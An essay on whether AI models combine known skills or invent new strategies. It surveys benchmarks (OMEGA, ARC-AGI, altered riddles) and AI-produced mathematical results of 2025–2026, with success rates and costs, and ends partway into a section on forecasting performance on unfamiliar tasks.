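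Even a trained model loses accuracy when it has to do several familiar tasks in a row. Zhang and colleagues chose 87 tasks that their trained model solved 97.5% of the time and joined them at random into chains of four. If the tasks had not interfered with each other, the model should have completed at least 0.975⁴, or 90%, of the chains. It completed 55.2%. Further training taught it to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh call of the whole system, which raised the figure to 77.5%. Suggesting this approach to the model without the further training lowered the figure to 47.2%.

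Frontier models normally work inside harnesses, so testing a model alone may understate what an agent can do. But when an agent succeeds, some of the credit for combining the skills may belong to whoever designed the harness or the training tasks.

Models can learn to recombine skills, including in arrangements they have not practised, but they usually need some practice at combining skills first. In these experiments, their accuracy dropped noticeably when a task required one or two more steps than they had practised. Most of the experiments trained small models on artificial tasks, so frontier models can probably handle more steps, but the experiments don't measure how many more.

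## Tests that require a new strategy

In experiments on recombination, researchers give a model the parts it needs and ask it to join them. To test for a new strategy, they need problems that known methods can't solve even in combination.

In the usual design, a model first practises on problems that one method solves, then gets similar-looking problems on which that method fails or takes far too long. If the model still succeeds, it has apparently found another method.

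A model could pass such a test without inventing a new method. The old method may still work in a way the designers overlooked, or the model may have learned the new one in pretraining. Researchers choose the practice problems, but nobody can read trillions of words of pretraining text to check whether the method appears there. Searching that text for the test questions would miss a textbook that teaches the same method with different numbers.

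Failure is easier to interpret than success, because a model that fails has neither invented the method nor recalled it when needed, whatever its training data contained.

### A controlled test in mathematics

OMEGA, a June 2025 benchmark based on Boden's three types of creativity, follows this design. Sun and colleagues wrote 40 problem generators, programs that fill a template with new numbers and calculate the right answer. They cover six areas of mathematics, including algebra, geometry and logic puzzles. Exploratory tests use harder problems of a kind the model was trained on. Compositional tests combine two skills from training, and transformative tests use problems for which the method learned in training is useless or very laborious.

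The letter-counting problem is one of the transformative tests. In training, the model has three *c*s, two *a*s and two *t*s, and must count the possible five-letter words. It can work through the cases by the number of *c*s:

- Three *c*s leave two places for the other letters, which gives 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 words.
- Two *c*s give 30 + 30 = 60 words.
- One *c* gives 30 words.
- With no *c*s there are only four letters, so no word is possible.

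The total is 130. In the test, the words have *n* letters and there are *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. Adding up every possible mix of letters now takes (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 − 3 cases, or 228 when *n* is 20. It is much quicker to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

However, a model can get this answer without the new strategy. Counting by cases gives 6 words when *n* is 2, 24 when it is 3, and 78 when it is 4. Each total is three less than a power of three, so a model could guess the formula from the pattern. Anyone who checked only the final answer would then wrongly conclude that the model had found the new strategy.

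In one of the algebra tests, the model is trained to solve equations by trying the fractions that the first and last coefficients allow. That method does fail on the test equation, *x*⁵ + 10*x*³ + 20*x* − 4 = 0, because no fraction solves it. Substituting *x* = *t* − 2/*t* turns it into *t*¹⁰ − 4*t*⁵ − 32 = 0, which is a quadratic equation in *t*⁵. But mathematicians have known how to solve equations of this form since the eighteenth century, so the trick is probably in the pretraining data.

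Sun and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test. Both models showed the same pattern.

Exploratory generalization clearly improved. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, the first model started at 30% accuracy and gained 61 points at the difficulty levels it had practised and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it gained 31 points at the practised levels and 8 points on harder problems. But on greatest common divisor problems, accuracy at the fifth difficulty level stayed at 3% after practice on the four easiest levels.

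Compositional gains were small, typically around 6 points or less. On transformative tests, accuracy stayed near zero in most of the seven settings. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but the researchers read the model's solutions and found that it still used the old method and succeeded on easy cases where that method happened to work.

This is good evidence that a modest amount of practice didn't lead these two models to new strategies, but much weaker evidence about the frontier models of late 2026, which are far larger and have had far more reinforcement learning.

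Several of the same researchers soon found a case in which reinforcement learning did produce a new algorithm. Their DELTA-Code benchmark, also from 2025, includes families of programming problems that the original model never solved in many attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions would have left nothing to reinforce, so the researchers first gave partial credit to programs that passed some of the checks. After a long period with almost no complete solutions, accuracy on some families rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The skill carried over to related problems and to some new combinations, but transformative problems remained difficult.

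That algorithm was new to the model, but AlphaTensor, a 2022 DeepMind system that was not a language model, used reinforcement learning to find algorithms that were new to everyone. One multiplies two 4 × 4 grids of numbers, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, with 47 multiplications instead of the previous best of 49. AlphaTensor also got a higher score for methods with fewer multiplications. In OMEGA an answer is simply right or wrong, which may partly explain why its models never got started on a new method.

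### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks in which every puzzle has its own rule. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, according to *ARC-AGI* by ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the series.

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as "fill every enclosed space with yellow", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but more complex rules.

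ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games without instructions. Chollet (2026) writes that an agent must explore each game, infer its goal, model how it works and plan a series of actions. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people took when they first played. To set this human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median for each level, counting only those who completed it.

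Scores on the first version of ARC-AGI were low for years and then jumped. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. On the second version, the best models still scored below 5% when ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* came out in May 2025. The top entry in that year's competition reached 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). ARC Prize (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26% on the third version when it opened.

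The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and most of the standard-harness figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
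|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

### Adaptation or preparation

The gap between the last two columns started an argument about what the scores measure. Constantin (2026) made the sceptical case about Astra, the GPT-6 model that scored 99.9%, in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July, when Bigio and Sanders complained in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that it threw away the model's reasoning between moves. Chollet replied that general settings open to every customer are fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark are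 not (reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

The harness explains less than Constantin's headline suggests. The adapter improves a model's memory but contains no knowledge of the games. The best score in the standard harness alone rose from below 1% in March to 81.2% in November.

A harness built for the benchmark can do much more. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 scored 95% on the public games with Schema and 13% without it. When a game went badly, the team reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which raised the score somewhat but can't explain most of such a large gap. So by July the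 model already had most of the skills these games needed but lacked a good way to organise them, which people supplied.

Targeted training is harder to rule out. A reader's comment on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argues that companies beat such benchmarks by creating large collections of similar games, so the model never faces a truly new situation. As a precedent, OpenAI trained o3 on the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles off the internet, which makes the answers hard to memorize, but a company can still train a model on the format.

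Such training can produce high scores. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 ARC Prize competition with a score of 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using a system made for the contest. On a much smaller scale, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on ARC puzzles for an hour and a half, and it solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles. The rules in those test puzzles are new, but Vakde points out that every concept in them also appears in the training puzzles.

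The best evidence of adaptation comes from watching a model play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects, controls and unfinished plans. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with the provider adapter at its highest effort setting. It could have learned a routine for working out rules by practicing on other games, but because the test games were hidden, it must have learned their specific rules as it played.

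Preparation and adaptation can therefore both be real, but we don't yet know how widely the routine works. GPT-5.6's results give some reason for caution. In July it scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although part of that gap arose because it lost its reasoning between moves. Two months later GPT-6 had nearly closed the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from training on similar games.

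High ARC-AGI scores are evidence against the strongest form of the limits claim, that models fail whenever they have no matching example. They are weaker evidence that models can find new strategies, because one strategy (guess a rule, test it, revise it) works on nearly every puzzle in the series. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize hopes to launch in early 2027, will focus on tasks that require inventing ideas.

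### Riddles with the trick removed

The tests so far measure whether a model can find an unfamiliar method. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) instead tests whether a model can avoid a familiar method when a simpler one would do. It uses 30 well-known riddles, each with a few words changed so that the trick no longer applies.

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The explanation is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up the horse's name is answering the original riddle.

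The researchers gave both versions of every riddle to nine models, ten times each. They also tested 100 adults, who each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
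| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

People found the altered riddles easier, as one would expect, but all nine models did worse on them than on the originals. About 91% of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles involved looking for a trick.

Memorization was part of the cause. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong, but the effect was modest. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of answering the altered version correctly were 24% lower, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 43%.

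A model that remembers a riddle doesn't always make the mistake, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could each recite 43% of the originals almost exactly, the highest share of any model, but they had the best and worst scores on the altered versions.

The comparison with people was not entirely fair. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so they had little chance to reconsider before answering, while the people had no time limit. The wording also encourages a clever answer, because people rarely ask "How is that possible?" about something ordinary. Fascendini and colleagues reply that a model that relies on such cues still isn't checking what the question requires. That describes these answers fairly, but frontier models normally reason before answering, and the study can't show how often they would make the same mistake after reasoning.

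### Two ways to fail

A model may fail because it has no suitable strategy, or because it has one but uses a more familiar one instead. The altered riddles are a clear example of the second kind of failure, since any of these models can count three days forward from Friday. The near-zero scores on OMEGA look more like the first kind, although a right-or-wrong score can't prove that.

One OMEGA result probably belongs with the riddles. In the test on matrix rank (the number of independent rows in a grid of numbers), the model solved 70% of the transformative problems before any practice. After it practised the standard method, its score rose by 56 points on ordinary problems but fell by 30 points on the transformative ones. The model already had an approach that worked, and practice most likely made it use that approach less often.

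People do this too. In a 1942 experiment, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. After several problems that needed the same long procedure, many people kept using it when a much shorter one would have worked. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 units, for example, they would measure 18 units as 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 instead of 15 + 3.

A model can also find the right idea and then drop it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports cases of this from a review of 160 replays of the two models, which both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In other cases, a model settled on a wrong idea and failed to abandon it.

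Experimenters can separate the two failures by giving increasing amounts of help.

1. Let the model try the problem many times.
2. Tell it that the usual method may not work here, without naming another.
3. Name the method that works.

If the model succeeds at either of the first two stages, it can come up with the strategy but tends to choose another. If it succeeds only at the third, it can carry out the strategy but probably can't come up with it. If it fails at all three, it may lack the skills to carry out the strategy.

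Repeated attempts are especially useful because they eventually reveal strategies that a model rarely chooses. If the model picks the right strategy 2% of the time, a single attempt will almost always miss it, but 100 attempts will include it about 87% of the time. Repeated failure can't prove that the model lacks the strategy, because a model that finds it once in a million attempts will look the same as one that never finds it in any practical test.

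## What AI solutions to open problems show about novelty

A model can't look up the answer to an open problem, because nobody has published one, but it may have learned the method from textbooks. When a model solves an open problem, experts therefore search for an overlooked earlier solution. They also check whether similar results have similar proofs and what methods earlier attempts used. Then they must judge which ideas in the proof are new.

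### From lost papers to new results

The twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks them on a website, where "open" could mean only that he hadn't heard of a solution. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine notes that some of these changes only recorded the rediscovery of an old proof.

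In October 2025 OpenAI claimed that its model had solved ten Erdős problems. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts how Bloom pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already in print. Finding them was still useful to mathematicians. Scientific American reports that AI tools then helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, based on a webpage started by the mathematician Terence Tao, and that most of this help was literature search.

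Later solutions were new. Tao reported that AI had solved problem 728 more or less on its own, after some feedback on a first attempt. Literature searches found similar results with similar proofs, but not the result itself. Tao noted that for most problems AI had solved earlier, someone had eventually found a published solution. The answer to 728 was new but the method was familiar, which makes the problem a variant in the broad sense. Most fully autonomous solutions at that stage were short and used a standard technique.

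Problem 1196 was less routine. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as the primes. People who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. OpenAI's GPT solved it without this step, though Tao told Nature that the solution implicitly linked numbers to probability. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, found the result "reasonably interesting", unlike other AI solutions of the preceding months. The model had clearly not copied the earlier attempts, although an approach that nobody had tried on this problem might be standard for others.

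In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of dots on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each dot away from the edges has four partners. If the spacing is 1/5, each has 12, because a dot three steps across and four steps up is also exactly one unit away (3² + 4² = 5²). As Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains, Erdős showed that a carefully chosen spacing does slightly better than a simple grid. He conjectured that nothing could do better than that, and most experts agreed.

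The model's counterexample used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people improved on it substantially within weeks. Litt called the counterexample the first result from an autonomous AI that was "exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). The result looks like recombination, because the ideas already existed in another field. But nobody had successfully applied them to this question in 80 years, and a model that could only return known solutions would not have contradicted what most experts believed.

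### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October 2026, is a stronger candidate for a new method. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which every item must get one of *k* colours, and each rule links two items so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it easily by picking an item, trying each of its *k* colours, and following the rules from there. The problem is harder when even the best colouring breaks a few rules, because following one of those rules spreads a mistake to other items.

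Suppose one puzzle has a colouring that obeys 99% of its rules, while no colouring of another obeys more than 1%. The conjecture is that telling such puzzles apart is NP-hard if there are enough colours, however close the two percentages are to 100 and zero. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Researchers had already worked out what would follow from a proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that for a large family of optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard technique called semidefinite programming is NP-hard. One of these problems is Max-Cut, where the goal is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and improving on that guarantee is NP-hard.

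Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for years. On the night of the release, she texted him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

A code in this sense replaces each of the *k* possible values with a long string of bits, so that a test can read only two bits and still tell, on average, whether the string represents one of those values. The usual choice, the long code, has one position for each of the 2ᵏ possible yes/no lists of length *k*. It represents value number *i* by copying the *i*th entry of every list. The short code saves space by using only some of these positions.

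The noise test picks a position, changes a few random entries in its list, and checks whether the bit at the new position is the same. With *k* = 100 and a 1% chance of changing each entry, a genuine string gives a different bit 1% of the time. A fake string that recorded whether each list had an odd number of yeses would give a different bit about 43% of the time, since (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2 ≈ 0.43.

Moshkovitz wrote that the new code was neither the long code nor the short code, but "some crazy recursive construction". The plan of pairing a code with a noise test was familiar, but the code itself was new to Moshkovitz, who knew the standard ones well. That goes beyond rearranging known parts, though it isn't a new strategy for the whole proof. Moshkovitz still thought a more natural code might also work, so the model had apparently used an approach that at least one leading expert wasn't considering.

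These were first impressions. Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs yet. Moshkovitz could quickly tell that the code wasn't a standard one, but ruling out that it came from some distant field would take longer. Poor references make that harder, because a borrowed idea looks new when its source isn't cited. Moshkovitz found many of the citations irrelevant, and Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, a project to rewrite OpenAI's papers, warn that the citations can be incomplete.

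Other specialists were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September, and three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result before OpenAI's proof came out. The model's code is no less new because people might eventually have proved the conjecture themselves.

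### A more objective test

Mathematicians sometimes prove that a technique can't solve a problem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, gives an example from P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Some arguments still hold when computers can consult an imaginary helper called an oracle. But some oracles make P equal NP and others make them differ, so no such argument can settle the question.

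A barrier result of this kind gives experts firmer evidence of novelty than their impressions do. If a model proves a theorem that a known technique provably can't reach, its proof must contain something beyond that technique. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't apply. Since the proof has a certificate in Lean, a language in which computers check proofs line by line, it must avoid those results somewhere, and that is a good place to look for its new ideas.

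The test has limits, because a barrier rules out one technique at a time, and a combination of two old techniques might get past it. Gasarch writes that researchers want a proof that known techniques won't solve a problem at all, which is much harder to get.

### Old ideas in distant places

Other results from October show that recombination can be very creative. A favourite trick of Roman Sauer's is to replace a curved space with a related object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports that the trick and two papers that use it appear in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335. Sauer had used the trick in unexpected contexts before, but still called these solutions "deeply creative" and was stunned that two such different problems needed it.

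A result can be important without using a very original method. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that determines how regularly the primes are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. In October OpenAI's model proved that none lies above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The number of primes below *x* is therefore within roughly *x*^(7/8) of its predicted value. For *x* = 10¹⁶, that margin is roughly 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ if every zero is on the centre line.

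Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that such a result had seemed like "complete science fiction". Yet in *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) quote an online verdict on its originality of "nothing much", though with a question mark. The proof includes a new sieve, a tool for filtering numbers, but the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

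The model's work on Hilbert's tenth problem departed further from earlier attempts. The problem asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that none can for solutions in whole numbers. They had been unable to extend this result to fractions because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers using only fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof does not require such a definition.

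Aaronson also highlights a faster way to multiply large square grids of numbers, which uses "a completely different approach" from earlier record-holders. For a grid of width *n*, the number of steps now grows as *n*^(9/4), compared with about *n*^2.37 before. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the steps by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. The numerical gain is small but the approach looks new, which is almost the reverse of the result about the zeros.

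### The Riemann hypothesis

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model and published an account of how they did it.

Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, limits how many solutions an equation can have. Stepanov constructs a polynomial of degree *D* that is zero *M* times over at every solution, just as (*x* − 1)³ is zero three times over at 1. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most *D*/*M* solutions. If *D* is 1,000 and *M* is 10, there are at most 100.

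Alpöge describes the new proof as a descendant of Stepanov's. The obstacle was that repeated zeros come from differentiation, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The proof creates a substitute by chaining together constructions called theta lifts, each of which imitates one repeat. Claude suggested that for numbers up to *X* the chain should have √*X* links, or a million links for numbers up to a trillion. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

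So the proof builds on a known argument, but carrying it over to whole numbers took new ideas. Alpöge had planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them "already new and shocking", and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me". Alpöge had also recognized one of OpenAI's recent arguments as Stepanov's without the repeated zeros. The known methods that AI systems can draw on now include some that other AI systems produced only weeks earlier.

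This account comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude, and other mathematicians can't yet assess the ideas for themselves. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers and confirmed every step within a day. Those checks establish that the theorem is true, but not how original the argument is. The mathematician Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, couldn't tell how much of Alpöge's success with AI was due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power (Persiflage, 2026, *Initial Thoughts on RH*).

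Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, posted on 2 December 2026, is even harder to judge. The conjecture is a set of predictions about class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from unique factorization into primes. According to *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026), a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Computers have checked the main theorems, but specialists have had only days to study the methods. Pagano's role also raises the same question about credit as Alpöge's.

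### A disputed discovery in biology

Mathematicians can compare a proof with everything in print, but in biology the most relevant earlier work may be unpublished. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Rodríguez Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained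 Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them.

Anthropic's denial and Mestre's explanation could both be true, because people can steer a search without having seen anyone else's results. Two teams looking for similar systems in the same databases might also find the same thing independently. The result fits all of these explanations, so records of the prompts, the agents' searches and the choices people made would be much better evidence.

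Even then, it would be hard to judge how novel the finding was, because as of early October nobody knew what the enzyme system did. A system that worked like a known type would be closer to a variant, while one with an unfamiliar function would be a bigger discovery, whoever made it.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using famous ones as a benchmark. They argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Solving a hard problem has usually been worthwhile because people had to develop new ideas that others could then use. A proof that nobody can follow solves the problem without giving people such ideas.

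In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that something isn't a proof unless people can share it, understand it and gain insight from it. That is a dispute about the word "proof", and it doesn't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Their concern still matters for judging novelty, because experts can't say whether an idea is new until they have found it in the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

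Understanding may come after the first proof. Tao distinguishes a theorem's first proof from its "right proof", and Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann argument enormously, probably soon. AI can help too. Gasarch mentions that Lance Fortnow, a co-blogger, asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one. A simpler version could change how original a result seems, in either direction. The strange new code might turn out to be an old construction, or a proof that looks like a series of standard steps might contain an idea that nobody had noticed.

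### How often models succeed

Famous successes reveal little about how often models fail. OpenAI's October release is more informative because the company also disclosed how many problems its model attempted, roughly 4,000. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the resulting 722 papers form 372 groups. If each group counts as one problem, the success rate is about 9%.

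That figure includes partial progress. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, so most of the successes did not come from searching for one object that breaks a rule.

The rate depends heavily on who chose the problems and how.

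| Problems | Tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | at least 5, by OpenAI's estimate | at least 50% |
| OpenAI's August results | about 500, by rumour | 10 | 2% |
| October release, any progress | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| October release, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |

First Proof is a set of research problems whose solutions experts had found but not yet published. OpenAI judged at least five of its ten answers likely to be correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Using unpublished solutions removes the risk that a model has read the answer, but it also guarantees that every problem has a proof that people could find. Open problems have no such guarantee, and some may be far beyond any current method.

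In August OpenAI published ten results on problems that it considered important to their fields. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems. An unnamed source, whom Persiflage (2026) quotes with some caution in *OpenAI, updated*, put the number of problems attempted at 500, which implies a success rate of 2%. A reader replied that OpenAI was rumoured to have plenty of unreleased results, in which case the true rate was higher. OpenAI had also announced a success rate of 45% before October, so the rates reported for one company in one year range from a few per cent to about half.

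### What the solved problems have in common

The October results are evidence against the idea that models have solved mostly obscure problems that few people had tried. Leech and colleagues report that the results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. That is a success rate of at least 18%, since OpenAI may not have tried all 500. The other 282 results came from at least 3,500 problems, a rate of at most about 8%.

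Part of the difference may be due to effort. The result on the zeros, for instance, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took much more computing. Important problems also have a larger literature, which gives a model more techniques to combine. But people have also worked on them more, so they had probably tried the obvious combinations.

All the problems could be stated precisely enough that someone could recognize a solution. Aaronson remarked that everyone who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems" was now in the same position as Moshkovitz. The success rates don't cover other parts of research, such as deciding which question to ask or inventing a concept that makes a subject easier to understand.

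Problems can also go from unsolved to solved quickly. For example, in October OpenAI's model proved a lower bound of order *n*³ on one measure of the complexity of the permanent, a quantity calculated from an *n* × *n* grid of numbers. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of a much stronger statement, VP ≠ VNP, which implies that no formula-like circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent.

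Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that such a circuit needs a size of at least about

*e*^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)),

where *c* is a constant, while OpenAI's has an exponent of 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial *n*ᵏ equals *e*^(*k* log *n*), so either bound eventually overtakes every polynomial. The different exponents suggest that the arguments differ at least in part. Two companies reaching the theorem on the same day also suggests that it had come within reach of the best models generally. A list of problems that models failed to solve in October was therefore already out of date in November.

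### The cost of a result

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average October result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this computing at $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as each success, each full solution cost about 17 times as much (4,000/234), or $1,700 to $17,000.

The August results give a similar figure. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000, or $200 each. If the rumour of 500 attempts is right and the failures cost the same, each success cost about $10,000. That is cheap compared with years of a mathematician's salary, but it leaves out the time people need to understand the proofs. The hardest problems also took far more computing than average.

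None of these figures measures the cost of a new method, because OpenAI counted solutions rather than new methods. Experts could estimate how often new methods appear by grading a random sample of the 372 results. If they graded 60 and judged three to contain a new method, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 14%. They would need to grade a sample of human papers in the same way for comparison. The human rate may be low too, since Sauer cites a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them.

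## How well scores on familiar tasks predict scores on unfamiliar ones

Forecasters extrapolate from a model's scores on familiar tasks to predict how it will do on unfamiliar ones. How well that works depends on whether they want to predict which of two models will do better (ranking), how well each will do (level), or how fast scores will rise (growth).

Suppose two models score 90% and 80% on familiar tasks, but 30% and 20% on unfamiliar ones. The familiar scores rank the models correctly, but a forecaster who expected the same scores on unfamiliar tasks would overestimate both by 60 points. If later versions score 95% and 90% on the familiar tasks, the forecaster can't tell from that alone whether the unfamiliar scores will rise by five points or by 50.

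### Accuracy on the line

The classic results come from image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set, but their ranking hardly changed.

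*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this to hundreds of models and many more pairs of tests, including one that used pictures from wildlife cameras in different places. In most pairs, out-of-distribution accuracy was close to a straight-line function of in-distribution accuracy.

The line appears after a probit transform, which turns each percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A score of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. If *x* is the transformed familiar score and *y* the transformed unfamiliar one, the line is

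*y* = *a* + *bx*,

where *a* is the intercept and *b* the slope. Take a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1. A familiar score of 90% becomes 1.28, subtracting 1 leaves 0.28, and converting back gives 61%.

| Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Gap |
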